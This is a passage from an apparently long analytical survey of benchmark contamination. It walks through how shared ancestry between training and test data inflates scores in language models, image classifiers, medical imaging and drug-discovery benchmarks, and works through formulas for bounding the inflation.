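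Leaks in RLVR data might also do little simply because the model never sees the reference answer during training. It only learns whether its own attempt was right, so a problem it always gets wrong teaches it almost nothing. Another experiment by Huang, Liu and colleagues supports this. They trained the 1.7B model only on the benchmark-derived questions, which include some from AMC23. It scored 42.7% on AMC23, while a model trained only on synthetic word problems scored 42.8%.

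If this explanation is right, the result doesn't apply to datasets such as Caco, where the model trains on worked solutions and can memorize them. A more informative experiment would use a base model with fully public training data, include Omni-MATH among the tests, repeat each run several times, and compare reinforcement learning with training on solutions.

### Where each method fails

As Li and colleagues acknowledge, reading documents can't reveal a source that the makers didn't report, whether they forgot it or wanted to conceal it. If T's makers had left Archive S out of their documentation, T would appear in the graph as an original dataset. Huang, Liu and colleagues found such omissions in later datasets, which had reused material from two older collections without explicit attribution. No agent could have learned of this reuse from the later datasets' documentation.

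Matching the datasets' contents doesn't depend on their makers' honesty, but it can miss heavily rewritten items, as in the detector tests described earlier. Documents are better in such cases, because one sentence describing the rewriting is enough to establish the link.

Matching also takes a lot of manual work. The ATLAS researchers inspected formats, judged doubtful matches and searched for missing sources by hand, and they covered only mathematics. They traced only a few branches back to datasets from around 2014, partly because older papers and datasets are disappearing. The document-reading program covered four fields and needs people mainly to check doubtful links, so it is much easier to extend to new datasets.

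### Using one method to check the other

Since the two methods fail for different reasons, each can correct some of the other's mistakes. For every link found in documents, one can count how many items came through. LIMO's link to Omni-MATH looks alarming in the graph, but an item count could show that it is harmless. The graph also connects DeepMath-103K to TheoremQA through a chain of four links, whereas ATLAS traces 97,025 questions associated with DeepMath to the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Both can be true if the datasets in between contained material from several places and DeepMath drew mostly on the Stack Exchange part.

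Many matching items in two datasets with no documented link suggest that someone left out a source, or that both datasets drew on a third. Dates and documents can help researchers decide which. The graph could also save labour in ATLAS's third stage, because researchers could start with a dataset's documented ancestors instead of guessing from the format of its questions.

A comparison would also give a rough estimate of how many links both methods miss. Suppose that, for some group of datasets, searching documents turns up 60 links and comparing contents turns up 50, with 40 in both lists. Comparing contents therefore found two thirds of the documented links (40 of 60). If it finds the same share of all links, the total is about 50 ÷ (2/3) = 75. The two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 links, so both methods missed about five. This estimate assumes that undocumented links are no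 harder to find in the contents than documented ones. People who conceal a source may also rewrite its items, which would make the real number of missing links higher.

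## Whether shared ancestry inflates claims of generalization

A link between a training set and a benchmark doesn't prove that scores on the benchmark are misleading. The argument that they are has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The training data and the test share an ancestor.
2. The model does better on the related test items than it would on unrelated items of equal difficulty.
3. People read the score as the model's ability on new items.
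4. So the generalization claim is too strong.

### Premise 1: the data share an ancestor

The first premise is often true. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks to see whether agents take them, cites a 2023 survey by Kapoor and Narayanan. They found that one of the most common types of leakage in the fields they covered was having samples from the same source in both the training and test sets. For example, if researchers split a hospital's scans at random, scans of the same patient can end up in both sets.

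Shared ancestry between training and test sets is too common to discredit a score by itself. The classical split deliberately draws both sets from the same source, so if a common source were enough to discredit a score, almost no score would be credible.

Some tests need training and test data that are related. *GDPevo* (2026) measures whether agents get better at business tasks through experience. It has 24 groups of tasks, each with five for training and five for testing in the same business environment. The test tasks recombine rules that the agent could have learned from different training tasks. If the two sets were unrelated, an agent that failed to improve might have had nothing useful to learn from. But if the training tasks demonstrated the whole test procedure, an improvement might only mean that the agent had reused a template. *GDPevo* therefore specifies what knowledge carries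 over from training and what changes at test time, which is more useful than knowing only that the two sets are related.

### Premise 2: the model does better on related items

Let *p* be the share of test items that have a relative in the training data. Let *a* be the model's accuracy on the unrelated items and *b* its accuracy on the related ones. Then:

score = (1 − p)a + pb = a + p(b − a)

The score exceeds *a* by p(b − a). Since *b* can't be greater than 1, the excess is never more than p(1 − a).

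In the worked example, 16% of Benchmark B's items are derived from items in training set T. A model that answers 60% of the unrelated items and 90% of the related ones correctly will score 0.84 × 0.60 + 0.16 × 0.90 = 64.8%, which is 4.8 points higher than its score on the unrelated items alone. If it answered all the related items correctly, the difference would be 6.4 points.

The maximum inflation is smaller for better models. If a model is 95% accurate on unrelated items, the same 16% could add at most 0.8 points to its score. But that would still remove 16% of its errors, which could change the ranking of two strong models with close scores.

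The premise is about items of equal difficulty, but real related items may be easier to begin with. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate in Olmo 3's training data. Suppose the model in the example would have got 75% of the related items right without help from T. The real inflation is then 0.16 × (0.90 − 0.75) = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points, which is half the estimate from a simple comparison.

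The formula can also understate the inflation, because training on related items may help with the rest of the test. The model's accuracy on the unrelated items is then already higher than it would have been without the related training data. Call the accuracy without that data *a₀* and the accuracy with it *a₁*. The excess over *a₀* is:

p(b − a₀) + (1 − p)(a₁ − a₀)

The simple formula omits the second term. If the model would have scored 50% without T, the excess is 0.16 × 0.40 + 0.84 × 0.10 = 14.8 points, while the ceiling calculated from *a₀* is 0.16 × 0.50 = 8 points. More than half of the inflation would come from items that have no relative in T.

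### What duplicates did to Olmo 3's scores

Spiesberger and colleagues provide the most direct test of the second premise. They first estimated how common duplicates are under their broad definition. Their embedding search covered all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 GB of text. For each programming problem, the judge assessed up to 100 of the closest matches from each training dataset, and a stronger model rechecked the pairs it accepted.

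Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of CodeForces problems had at least one duplicate. The CodeForces figure falls to 28.4% when counting only each problem's closest match.

These duplicates may not share an ancestor with the benchmarks. One MBPP task is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate in the training data is another function that does this. Programmers often write such functions, so the match could be a coincidence, but coincidental duplicates still count for the second premise.

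Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half of a benchmark and tested it on the original items of both halves. They did this for MBPP, for logic-grid puzzles from ZebraLogic and for murder mysteries from MuSR, a benchmark of long stories that require deduction. Some runs used exact copies of the items, and others used new versions that the researchers had made. For each benchmark they also picked a control, a different benchmark from a similar field. This table gives accuracy in percent for some of the runs:

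| Training items | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Control, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR, new stories with the same solution | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3 → 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
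| MBPP, new wording and solutions | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

On MuSR, training on exact copies of half the items raised accuracy on the whole benchmark from 66.0% to about 87.6%. This gain of 21.6 points exceeds the ceiling for p = 0.5, which is 0.5 × 0.34 = 17 points. Someone who saw only the finished model and compared its accuracy on the copied and uncopied halves would estimate the inflation at 0.5 × (87.9 − 87.3) = 0.3 points.

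The likely reason is that the unseen mysteries were related to those in the other half, since the same program generated all the stories, each from a logic tree with branches for things like means, motive and opportunity. With p = 1, the ceiling would be 34 points, and the gain would be well below it.

Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that training on some items helps with the rest of the benchmark but not with related benchmarks. The evidence that it doesn't help with related benchmarks is weak. Olmo 3 scores close to chance on the control for MuSR, a set of detective puzzles, so a modest improvement in deduction might not show. The control for ZebraLogic consists of science questions rather than logic puzzles. Some of the MuSR gain may also come from the worked solutions used in training, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, since solutions from a better teacher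 model gave larger gains.

On MBPP, training on exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the seen half and 2.4 on the unseen half, which looks like memorization. Training on the new versions raised accuracy on both halves about equally, and raised the score on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, by almost 12 points. That looks more like an improvement in programming, although the test is small and the 7.2-point gain on the unseen half is only about 1.5 times its standard error.

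Duplicates can also do little or nothing to raise scores, as with ZebraLogic. Paraphrases barely changed the scores, and paraphrased puzzles that were also reordered and moved to new subjects (from colours to shapes, for example) lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on both halves. The label "unseen" is also misleading here, because Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data already contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the benchmark. The model's reported ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that training stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies are the likely cause. Even if the copies caused the whole 4.5-point rise, that is about an eighth of the 35 points that the simple formula would allow.

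The fine-tuning runs above used nothing but duplicates, which is unrealistic. In a further experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples and compared them with models for which they had replaced 500 of the examples with MuSR duplicates. There were four duplicates for each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, the gains over the clean runs were as follows:

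| Model | Seen items | Unseen items |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

All the gains on unseen items are statistically significant, but the one for Olmo is the least convincing. Halfway through training there was no difference on those items, and part of the later gap arose because the clean model got worse.

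The researchers estimated that a typical MBPP item has four duplicates per 10,000 examples. MBPP consists of simple, common tasks, whereas they found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's post-training data or their pretraining sample, so the experiment probably overstates the effect on a benchmark like MuSR. At the MBPP rate, duplicates of a 250-item benchmark would make up as much as 10% of the training data, though less if many examples duplicate several items at once.

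The second premise is therefore true for some benchmarks and some kinds of training, and the effect has to be measured for each case. Exact copies raised scores on all three benchmarks here, but removing leaked items in the ATLAS experiment didn't lower scores.

### Fresh test items as a control

One way to measure this inflation is to write new items using the old benchmark's method and test the same models on both sets. If the new items are equally difficult and no model has trained on them, a lower score on the new set means the old score was inflated.

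Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, did this for TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. They call such a set a retro-holdout, because it stands in for a part of the benchmark that its makers could have held back but didn't. They used no language models to write it, and they accepted it only after four tests had failed to tell it apart from the original:

- Three older models, trained before TruthfulQA came out, scored about the same on both sets.
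- A measure of how similar the questions within each set are to one another gave no significant difference.
- A classifier trained to tell the sets apart was right 53.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.
- People who saw two old questions and one new one picked out the new one 31.3% of the time, slightly less than the 33.3% expected by chance.

Some of the 20 models from that time scored as much as 16 points higher on the original questions. The difference was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. Other researchers had already asked these three models to fill in a missing wrong answer from TruthfulQA. Mistral 7B reproduced the answer exactly in 15% of cases, the highest rate of the three, yet it had the smallest difference in score. With only three models, that may be chance, but it suggests that verbatim recall is a poor guide to how inflated a score is.

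The first of the four tests is the most important because it separates memorization from difficulty. A model that predates the benchmark can't have memorized it, so if it also does worse on the new items, they must be harder. But this test also has the least power. The uncertainty for two of the three older models was 7 to 8 points, enough to hide a real difference in difficulty. Old models are also weak, and a weak model may fail the hard questions in both sets, even if those in one set are harder.

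Difficulty could hardly explain a 16-point gap, but it might explain much of a small one. The study also covers only one category of TruthfulQA. For much of the rest of the benchmark, its creators kept only questions that a version of GPT-3 answered wrongly. That model is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the selection.

Few fresh test sets have met even this standard. GSM1k, a new set of questions in the style of GSM8K, also came out in 2024, and its makers reported drops of up to 13%. A classifier built by Haimes and colleagues could distinguish the 50 questions that were public from GSM8K's, though only slightly, so some of the reported drop might come from differences between the questions.

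### The ImageNet retest

The best-known fresh samples are new test sets of images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new photographs for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. They used the original sources and annotator instructions, and for ImageNet they chose photographs from a similar period. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best model's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

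"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" divides the difference between models' scores on the old and new test sets into three parts. The generalization gap is the random error from using a limited number of new images. The adaptivity gap arises because developers have tuned their models to the old test set. The distribution gap arises because the new images differ systematically from the old ones, for example by being harder. With 10,000 images, random error is at most about 1 point, which leaves open how much of the drop comes from each of the other two gaps.

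The scores fell a lot, but the order of the models hardly changed. The original leader on ImageNet came third on the new images, the fourth-placed model came first, and AlexNet, a much older model, was 64th both times. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If later models' progress had come from tuning on the old test, each extra point should have corresponded to less than one point on the new images. Recht and colleagues therefore consider tuning an unlikely explanation for the drops.

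That argument doesn't rule out inflation that affects all models alike, as they acknowledge. If every model had learned the answers to the same 10% of the old test, the inflation formula would give an old score of 0.1 + 0.9a. Each extra point on the old test would then correspond to 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 points on new images, which matches the observed ratio. The size of the drop is better evidence. Under the same assumption, a model that scored 76% on the old test would get (0.76 − 0.10)/0.90 ≈ 73% on the new one, a drop of less than 3 points, but the actual drop was about 12 points.

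Difficulty is the better explanation. While building the new ImageNet set, Recht and colleagues recorded each photograph's selection frequency, the share of annotators who agreed that it showed the object in its label. They made three test sets from the same pool, with different rules for choosing images:

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 73% | −11.8 points |
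| Only images with at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Images with the highest frequency | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of images alone changed accuracy by almost 14 points, even though all three sets were correctly labelled. The result on the matched set was still puzzling, because its images should have been no harder than the old ones, which had a selection frequency of 71%.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found the error in the matching. With only about ten annotators per image, the measured frequency depends partly on luck. They compare this to sorting coins. If we flip many two-headed coins and many fair coins ten times each, about one in 1,000 of the fair coins will land heads every time and look two-headed. Similarly, some unclear photographs got a high frequency by luck, and the matching procedure treated them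 as equivalent to clear ones. The old images had already passed a quality filter, so fewer of them were unclear.

Engstrom and colleagues used 40 new annotators per image and measured average frequencies of 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. Other small differences between the images might account for some of the remainder, as might tuning to the old test.

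A simple model by Recht and colleagues shows how a harder test can lower scores without changing rankings. A classifier with skill *s* gets an image of difficulty *τ* right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If all images have difficulty 0, classifiers with skills of 1 and 0.5 score 84% and 69%. If every image has difficulty 0.5, they score 69% and 50%. The order stays the same, and the gap grows from 15 to 19 points. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a study of what benchmark scores can justify, scores on the newer image datasets LAIONet and ImageNot were also much lower than on ImageNet, but rankings were stable.

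Testing a model on fresh questions of the same kind can detect memorization of particular questions, but not preparation for the whole type. In the MuSR experiment, a model trained on duplicates of half the mysteries did just as well on the other half, so it would presumably also do well on new mysteries from the same generator. The gap between old and new items would then be close to zero, although training on the duplicates had raised both scores by about 20 points.

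### Premise 3: people read the score as ability on new items

Whether that preparation counts as inflation depends on what the score is supposed to show. Scoring 87% on unseen mysteries accurately shows that the model can solve new murder mysteries of the MuSR kind, however it learned to do so. But the score is misleading as evidence that the model is good at deduction, unless the improvement carries over to other problems.

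*The Benchmarking Epistemology* treats generalizing from a benchmark to a broader task as a separate inference with its own conditions. The benchmark has to capture the essential aspects of the task and represent the relevant cases well. ImageNet's pictures, for example, have to cover the full range of things that each label can mean. This inference can fail even without contamination. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) compared ImageNet accuracy with accuracy on several practical image tasks. For all but one task, a model's average accuracy on the other practical tasks contained information that its ImageNet score did not.

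One can also reject the third premise by saying that novelty isn't the point. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss this objection to their own work. Developers may want to include every common task in the training data, and a company that needs help with routine forms won't care whether the model has seen nearly identical ones. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this goal as legitimate, but argue that developers should then say openly that the score no longer measures performance on unseen data. That seems right, because a benchmark score can be good evidence that a model is useful but poor evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar problem.

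### The case for training on related items

The strongest objection to the whole argument is that people normally learn from related examples. Students practise on past exam papers, and we still accept that they have learned mathematics. Training on versions of MBPP problems raised HumanEval scores, apparently because the related items taught a broader skill. Subtracting all the benefit of related training data from the MBPP score would also subtract some real programming ability.

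In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) treat training on the test data as wrongful, but not what they call training on the test task, such as including task-relevant data in pretraining. Training on the test task still complicates comparisons, since one family of models may look superior only because its developers prepared it more thoroughly for the test.

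One remedy is to give every model the same preparation before testing. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) fine-tuned 61 models on data for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them on it, and found that related benchmarks then agreed better. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gets a similar effect with reinforcement learning at test time, which needs no separate training data. These scores measure a model's potential after preparation, so they are more useful for choosing a model to fine-tune than for judging one as released.

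Rankings may also stay correct when scores are inflated, but only if the models had similar exposure. Suppose model X gets 60% of unrelated items right and model Y gets 57%. If both trained on T and get 90% of the related items right, they score 64.8% and 62.3% on Benchmark B, which is the correct order. If only Y trained on T, X scores 60% and Y still scores 62.3%, so the weaker model ranks higher. The ImageNet models all learned from the same training set, which may be one reason their ranking was so stable. Language models come from companies with different and mostly secret training data, so we can't assume the same for them.

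### Narrower claims that remain justified

A ranking is justified if the models had the same exposure to related data, or if it also holds on fresh items that none of them has seen. Even on fresh items, some models may be better prepared for that type of question. Small differences in rank need extra caution because inflation brings scores closer together even when it affects every model equally. In the example with X and Y, a real difference of 3 points shrinks to 2.5.

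A claim that a model can handle items of the same kind is justified if the model does well on a fresh sample of comparable difficulty. A broader claim, such as that the model can reason, requires it to score well above chance on a test with a different origin and format. For a claim about learning from experience, related training data is fine as long as the makers specify what it shares with the test, as *GDPevo* does.

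If we know the fraction *p* of items that are related, we can use a contaminated score to put a lower bound on the model's accuracy on the unrelated items. In the worst case, the model got every related item right, so its accuracy on the rest is at least (score − *p*)/(1 − *p*). A score of 64.8% on Benchmark B with *p* = 0.16 implies at least 0.488/0.84 ≈ 58% on the unrelated items, close to the true 60%. With *p* = 0.5, the same score would guarantee only about 30%. The bound is only as reliable as the estimate of *p*. It also applies only to the model as trained, so it doesn't estimate what the model would have scored without the related data.

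## Capability results distorted by shared ancestry

When researchers discover that a test and a training set are related, they usually repair one of them and score the models again. Scores tend to fall, but the repair often also changes the labels, the class balance or the difficulty of the test. The cases below come from mathematics, image recognition, medicine, chemistry and software security. For some of them, the published numbers are enough to calculate how much of the fall was due to copied examples.

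### How most of the MATH test set became training data

MATH originally had 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems. Lightman and colleagues used it in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) to train a process reward model, which rates every step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They collected about 800,000 human judgements on individual steps of model-written solutions and released them as PRM800K. They also moved 4,500 of MATH's test problems into the training set to reduce overfitting to the original 7,500 (*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, 2026). The remaining 500 test problems are now called MATH-500.

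Either way of dividing MATH is sound by itself, but mixing the two is not:

| Training problems | Test problems | Share of the test in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| MATH's original 7,500 | MATH's original 5,000 | 0% |
| MATH's original 7,500 | MATH-500 | 0% |
| PRM800K's 12,000 | MATH-500 | 0% |
| PRM800K's 12,000 | MATH's original 5,000 | 90% |

By the inflation formula, a model that can solve 60% of unfamiliar problems could score as much as 96% in the last row. The benchmarks' names make this mistake easier to make. For example, *A Gradient Perspective* uses "Math-500" for the whole of MATH, including the original training problems.

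Datasets built on PRM800K's split have the same problem. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) presents Epic50k, a training set based on 3,500 of the 12,000 questions. Since 4,500 of the 12,000 were once test problems, about 1,300 of Epic50k's questions should be too, or 26% of the original test set. The paper sets MATH-500 aside for testing, so its own split is clean, but anyone who trains on Epic50k and tests on the original 5,000 problems will get a contaminated score. *VersaPRM* (2025) lists the training data of six open reward models for mathematics, four of which used PRM800K itself.

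*ProcessBench* (2024) tests whether models can find the mistake in a step-by-step solution, and it includes problems from the original MATH test set. The paper also trained a reward model on PRM800K for comparison, but first had to remove the training samples that shared a problem with the benchmark. As a result, there is no inflated score to compare with the corrected one.

Lightman and colleagues first reported that their reward model solved 78% of the problems in MATH-500 by picking the best of many attempts. The clash doesn't affect this score, but ordinary contamination may. They had tried to remove all MATH problems from the other training data by matching text, but they acknowledge that reworded problems could have slipped through and slightly inflated the score. They point out that the reward model often picked out correct solutions to problems that the underlying model solved only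 a few percent of the time. That model had probably not memorized those problems, but this doesn't rule out that it had memorized the ones it solved easily. Their better evidence is that they got similar results on problems that were certainly uncontaminated.

### Duplicates in CIFAR

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from Tiny Images, a dataset of about 80 million web images. Each CIFAR dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The web contains many versions of the same photograph, with different cropping or colours, so one can end up in the training set and another in the test set.

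Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, searched CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for test images that duplicate training images. They trained a small neural network on the training images and used it to find the most similar training image for each test image. An annotator then inspected the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 in a row that were clearly different. The search found duplicates for 286 test images in CIFAR-10 and 891 in CIFAR-100. These counts depend on what one considers a duplicate. Recht and colleagues had earlier put the share for CIFAR-10 at 8%, more than twice what Barz and Denzler found.

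Barz and Denzler replaced these images, along with some duplicates within the test sets, with new ones from Tiny Images. They called the repaired benchmarks ciFAIR and tested six models on both versions. These are the error rates in percent:

| Model | CIFAR-10 → ciFAIR-10 | CIFAR-100 → ciFAIR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-11 | 5.91 → 6.43 | 27.82 → 31.34 |
| ResNet-110 | 5.26 → 5.77 | 26.05 → 29.24 |
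| WRN-28-10 | 3.89 → 4.25 | 18.95 → 21.48 |
| DenseNet-BC | 3.90 → 4.20 | 18.62 → 21.02 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 3.56 → 3.95 | 18.38 → 20.84 |
| PyramidNet | 3.58 → 4.00 | 17.05 → 19.38 |

The models clearly benefited from the duplicates. ResNet-110 made no errors on the duplicated images in CIFAR-10, and its error rate on those in CIFAR-100 was 2.9%, compared with 26% on the whole test set.

But the loss of the duplicates explains only part of the increase in errors. All of ResNet-110's 526 errors on CIFAR-10 were on the 9,714 images without a duplicate in the training set. If Barz and Denzler had deleted the duplicates without replacing them, its error rate would have been 526/9,714 = 5.41%, an increase of 0.15 points. The actual increase was 0.51 points, so the new images must be harder than the average old one. The same calculation for CIFAR-100 gives an increase of about 2.3 points from deletion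 alone, out of an actual 3.2. The duplicates therefore account for roughly 30% of the increase on CIFAR-10 and 70% on CIFAR-100. The new images may be harder because Barz and Denzler accepted only those that didn't closely resemble any existing image, which favours unusual pictures.

### Duplicates across image datasets

Modern image models often train on hundreds of millions of web images and are tested on benchmarks also collected from the web. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) looked for duplicates within and between seven well-known datasets. They represented each image as a vector using CLIP, an embedding model for images and text, and compared the vectors by cosine similarity. They counted two images as identical if the similarity was at least 0.98, and as nearly identical if it was between 0.95 and 0.98.

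They found duplicates in every dataset they examined. LAION, a training set of about 400 million images, contained 10.67% of the test images from OpenImages, 9.60% from TextCaps, 4.64% from ImageNet, 4.59% from COCO and 1.81% from Flickr30k. The figures for OpenImages and TextCaps aren't independent, because TextCaps is a subset of OpenImages with new captions. All the rates are probably too low, because the 0.95 threshold caught only 16% of the copies that the researchers cropped, rotated or recoloured to test it.

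A model trained on LAION scored 67.7% on the ImageNet images that have an identical or nearly identical copy in LAION, and 53.5% on the rest. The copied images make up less than 5% of the test, so leaving them out lowers the overall score by only 0.6 points. Copying may not explain the whole 14-point difference, because pictures that appear all over the web may be unusually clear examples of their subject, and thus easier. Testing the same images on a model never trained on LAION would help to settle this.

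Duplicates can also lower a score. Ramos and colleagues found 789 images in ImageNet's validation set (its usual test set) that were identical to training images. ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, classified only 30% of them correctly, compared with 80% for the whole test. Of the 789, 778 have a different label in the training set, and the model often gave the label it had learned. It classified the other 11 correctly. ImageNet's makers may have removed duplicates within each class but missed those filed under two classes. Without the 789 images, the model's accuracy rises from 80.4% to 81.2%.

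### Merged collections of medical scans

In 2020, researchers rushed to train models that could detect COVID-19 in X-rays and CT scans. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 61 of the better-documented studies. Reported accuracies for X-ray models ranged from 88% to 99%, but Roberts and colleagues concluded that none of the models in the review was fit for clinical use.

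Many of the studies relied on what the reviewers call Frankenstein datasets, which are assembled from other datasets and redistributed under a new name. One team combined several collections without realizing that one of them already contained another, so its dataset included the same scans twice. Anybody could upload images to many of the public collections, which made further duplicates likely.

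Thirteen of the 61 studies reported an external test, meaning one on data from a different source than the training data. In one of these, the most extreme case, the supposedly external dataset already contained both training datasets, so the researchers tested the model on its own training images. Many papers also credited a widely used pneumonia collection to the person who uploaded it to Kaggle instead of to its creators.

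Differences between the image sources probably contributed more to the high accuracies than copying did, and deleting duplicates would not remove those differences. That pneumonia collection, which 16 of the studies used for comparison, consists of X-rays of children aged one to five, so a model can tell them from adult COVID-19 patients by recognizing children. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes datasets in which all the positive images came from one source and all the negative ones from another. Any difference between the sources, such as how the hospital positioned patients, then predicts the diagnosis perfectly. Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model could identify the source of an X-ray almost perfectly even with the lungs blanked out.

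Roberts and colleagues give no corrected scores, but a study of brain scans shows that deletion can achieve little. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) examined the most popular public collection for classifying brain tumours, which its maker built by merging three older ones. One of these, SARTAJ, is also a popular benchmark, and some papers use it and the merged collection as if they were independent.

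The audit found relatives of the test images in three forms:

- 28.8% of the test images had a near-identical copy in the training set.
- 95.5% of the test images that the researchers could trace to a patient came from someone who also had scans in the training set. The only one of the three sources with patient identifiers has 3,064 images from just 233 patients.
- File properties such as image dimensions and file size, with no picture at all, were enough to separate tumour from no tumour with 95.9% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class).

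Vangala and colleagues trained nine types of model and removed every copied image from the test. Balanced accuracy changed by less than one point on average, which they call unexpected. But the inflation formula rules out a large change for such accurate models. If a model scores 97% on the unrelated images, the copies can add at most 0.288 × 3 ≈ 0.9 points. The stable scores therefore don't show that the models ignored the copies. They do support the researchers' warning that a stable score doesn't prove that a benchmark is sound, because the patients and sources still overlap after the copies are removed.

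Developers have continued to wrongly call related data external since the pandemic. WSI-VQA is a set of questions about microscope slides of tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive often used for training data. According to *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026), the developers of the SlideChat model noticed that the test overlapped with their training data and reported a score of 60.1% on a filtered version. The developers of five later models used the unfiltered test, with its overlapping patient cases, and presented the results as external validation.

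### An audit of drug-discovery benchmarks

Schuh, Daniluk and Sieber audited 51 benchmarks for predicting how molecules behave as drugs in *Auditing widely used biomolecular benchmarks reveals systematic data inconsistencies* (July 2026). Their software converts each molecule to a standard text notation, then looks for molecules that appear in both the training and test sets and for molecules with conflicting labels.

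The audit found overlap in the vast majority of the datasets. The main exception was a newer platform, Polaris, where only one of seven benchmarks had overlap. The 51 benchmarks are not all independent evidence, because two of the databases appear four times each, divided into training and test sets in different ways, and a small dataset called FreeSolv is part of two of the collections.

Most of the benchmarks have modest overlap. The highest rate in the audit, relative to dataset size, was 4.95%, in a test of how quickly liver cells break down a drug. Datasets that pair drugs with proteins have much more overlap on the drug side, but a drug may legitimately appear in both sets with different proteins.

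Chemistry World's *Benchmark flaws may be distorting AI drug-discovery leaderboards* correctly reported that benchmark flaws can change which algorithms appear to work best. Schuh and colleagues deliberately varied the composition of the test sets and checked whether the leading model changed. It did, particularly when they increased the share of molecules with conflicting labels. Copied molecules weren't the main cause. The experiment shows that a ranking can depend on label errors, but not that removing the copies would change the leading model.

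Some public rankings of drug-discovery models have more direct problems. *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting* examined the top three models on each of 22 leaderboards from Therapeutics Data Commons (TDC), one of the collections in Schuh and colleagues' audit. Only three models passed every check. Many of the others failed because their code was missing or wouldn't run, but the auditors also found leakage in three models. They then deliberately tuned their own models on the public test set, which substantially raised the models' scores and ranks.

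Public drug databases copy from one another. In *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), AI agents searching for extra training data repeatedly proposed databases compiled from the same sources as the TDC benchmarks. For a benchmark on how long drugs stay in the body, the overlap was about 88%, and the system rejected the data.

Overlap with training data can also fall almost entirely in one class. The DUD-E benchmark tests whether a model can pick out molecules that bind to a protein from decoys that don't. *When Does Context Help?* (2026) reports that, averaged over ten proteins, 50% of the binding molecules were in training data from ChEMBL, a large public database, but only 0.08% of the decoys were. A model could therefore score well just by ranking molecules from its training data above the others.

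### PDBbind and its test set

PDBbind is a collection of protein–ligand complexes, which are structures of proteins with a small molecule (the ligand) attached, and measurements of how tightly the two bind. Researchers train models on it and test them on CASF, a set of complexes from the same collection. They exclude the CASF complexes from training, but many closely related ones remain. *The Impact of Data on Structure-Based Binding Affinity Predictions* notes that every protein in the main test set, and a third of the ligands, also occur in the training data.

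Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, compared every training complex with every test complex. They counted two complexes as related if their proteins had similar shapes, their ligands were chemically similar and sat in a similar position, and their measured binding strengths were close. By this definition, 49% of the CASF complexes were related to a training complex. The researchers removed those training complexes, which made up 4% of the training data, then removed another 7.8% to reduce repetition within the training data, and called the result CleanSplit.

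The table shows the typical error on the 285 complexes in the 2016 version of CASF. The scale is logarithmic, so an error of 1 means the prediction is off by a factor of ten.

| Method | Trained on PDBbind | Trained on CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five most similar training complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Pafnucy, a neural network from 2018 | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS, the researchers' own model | 1.223 | 1.308 |
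| GEMS without any information about the protein | 1.424 | 1.572 |

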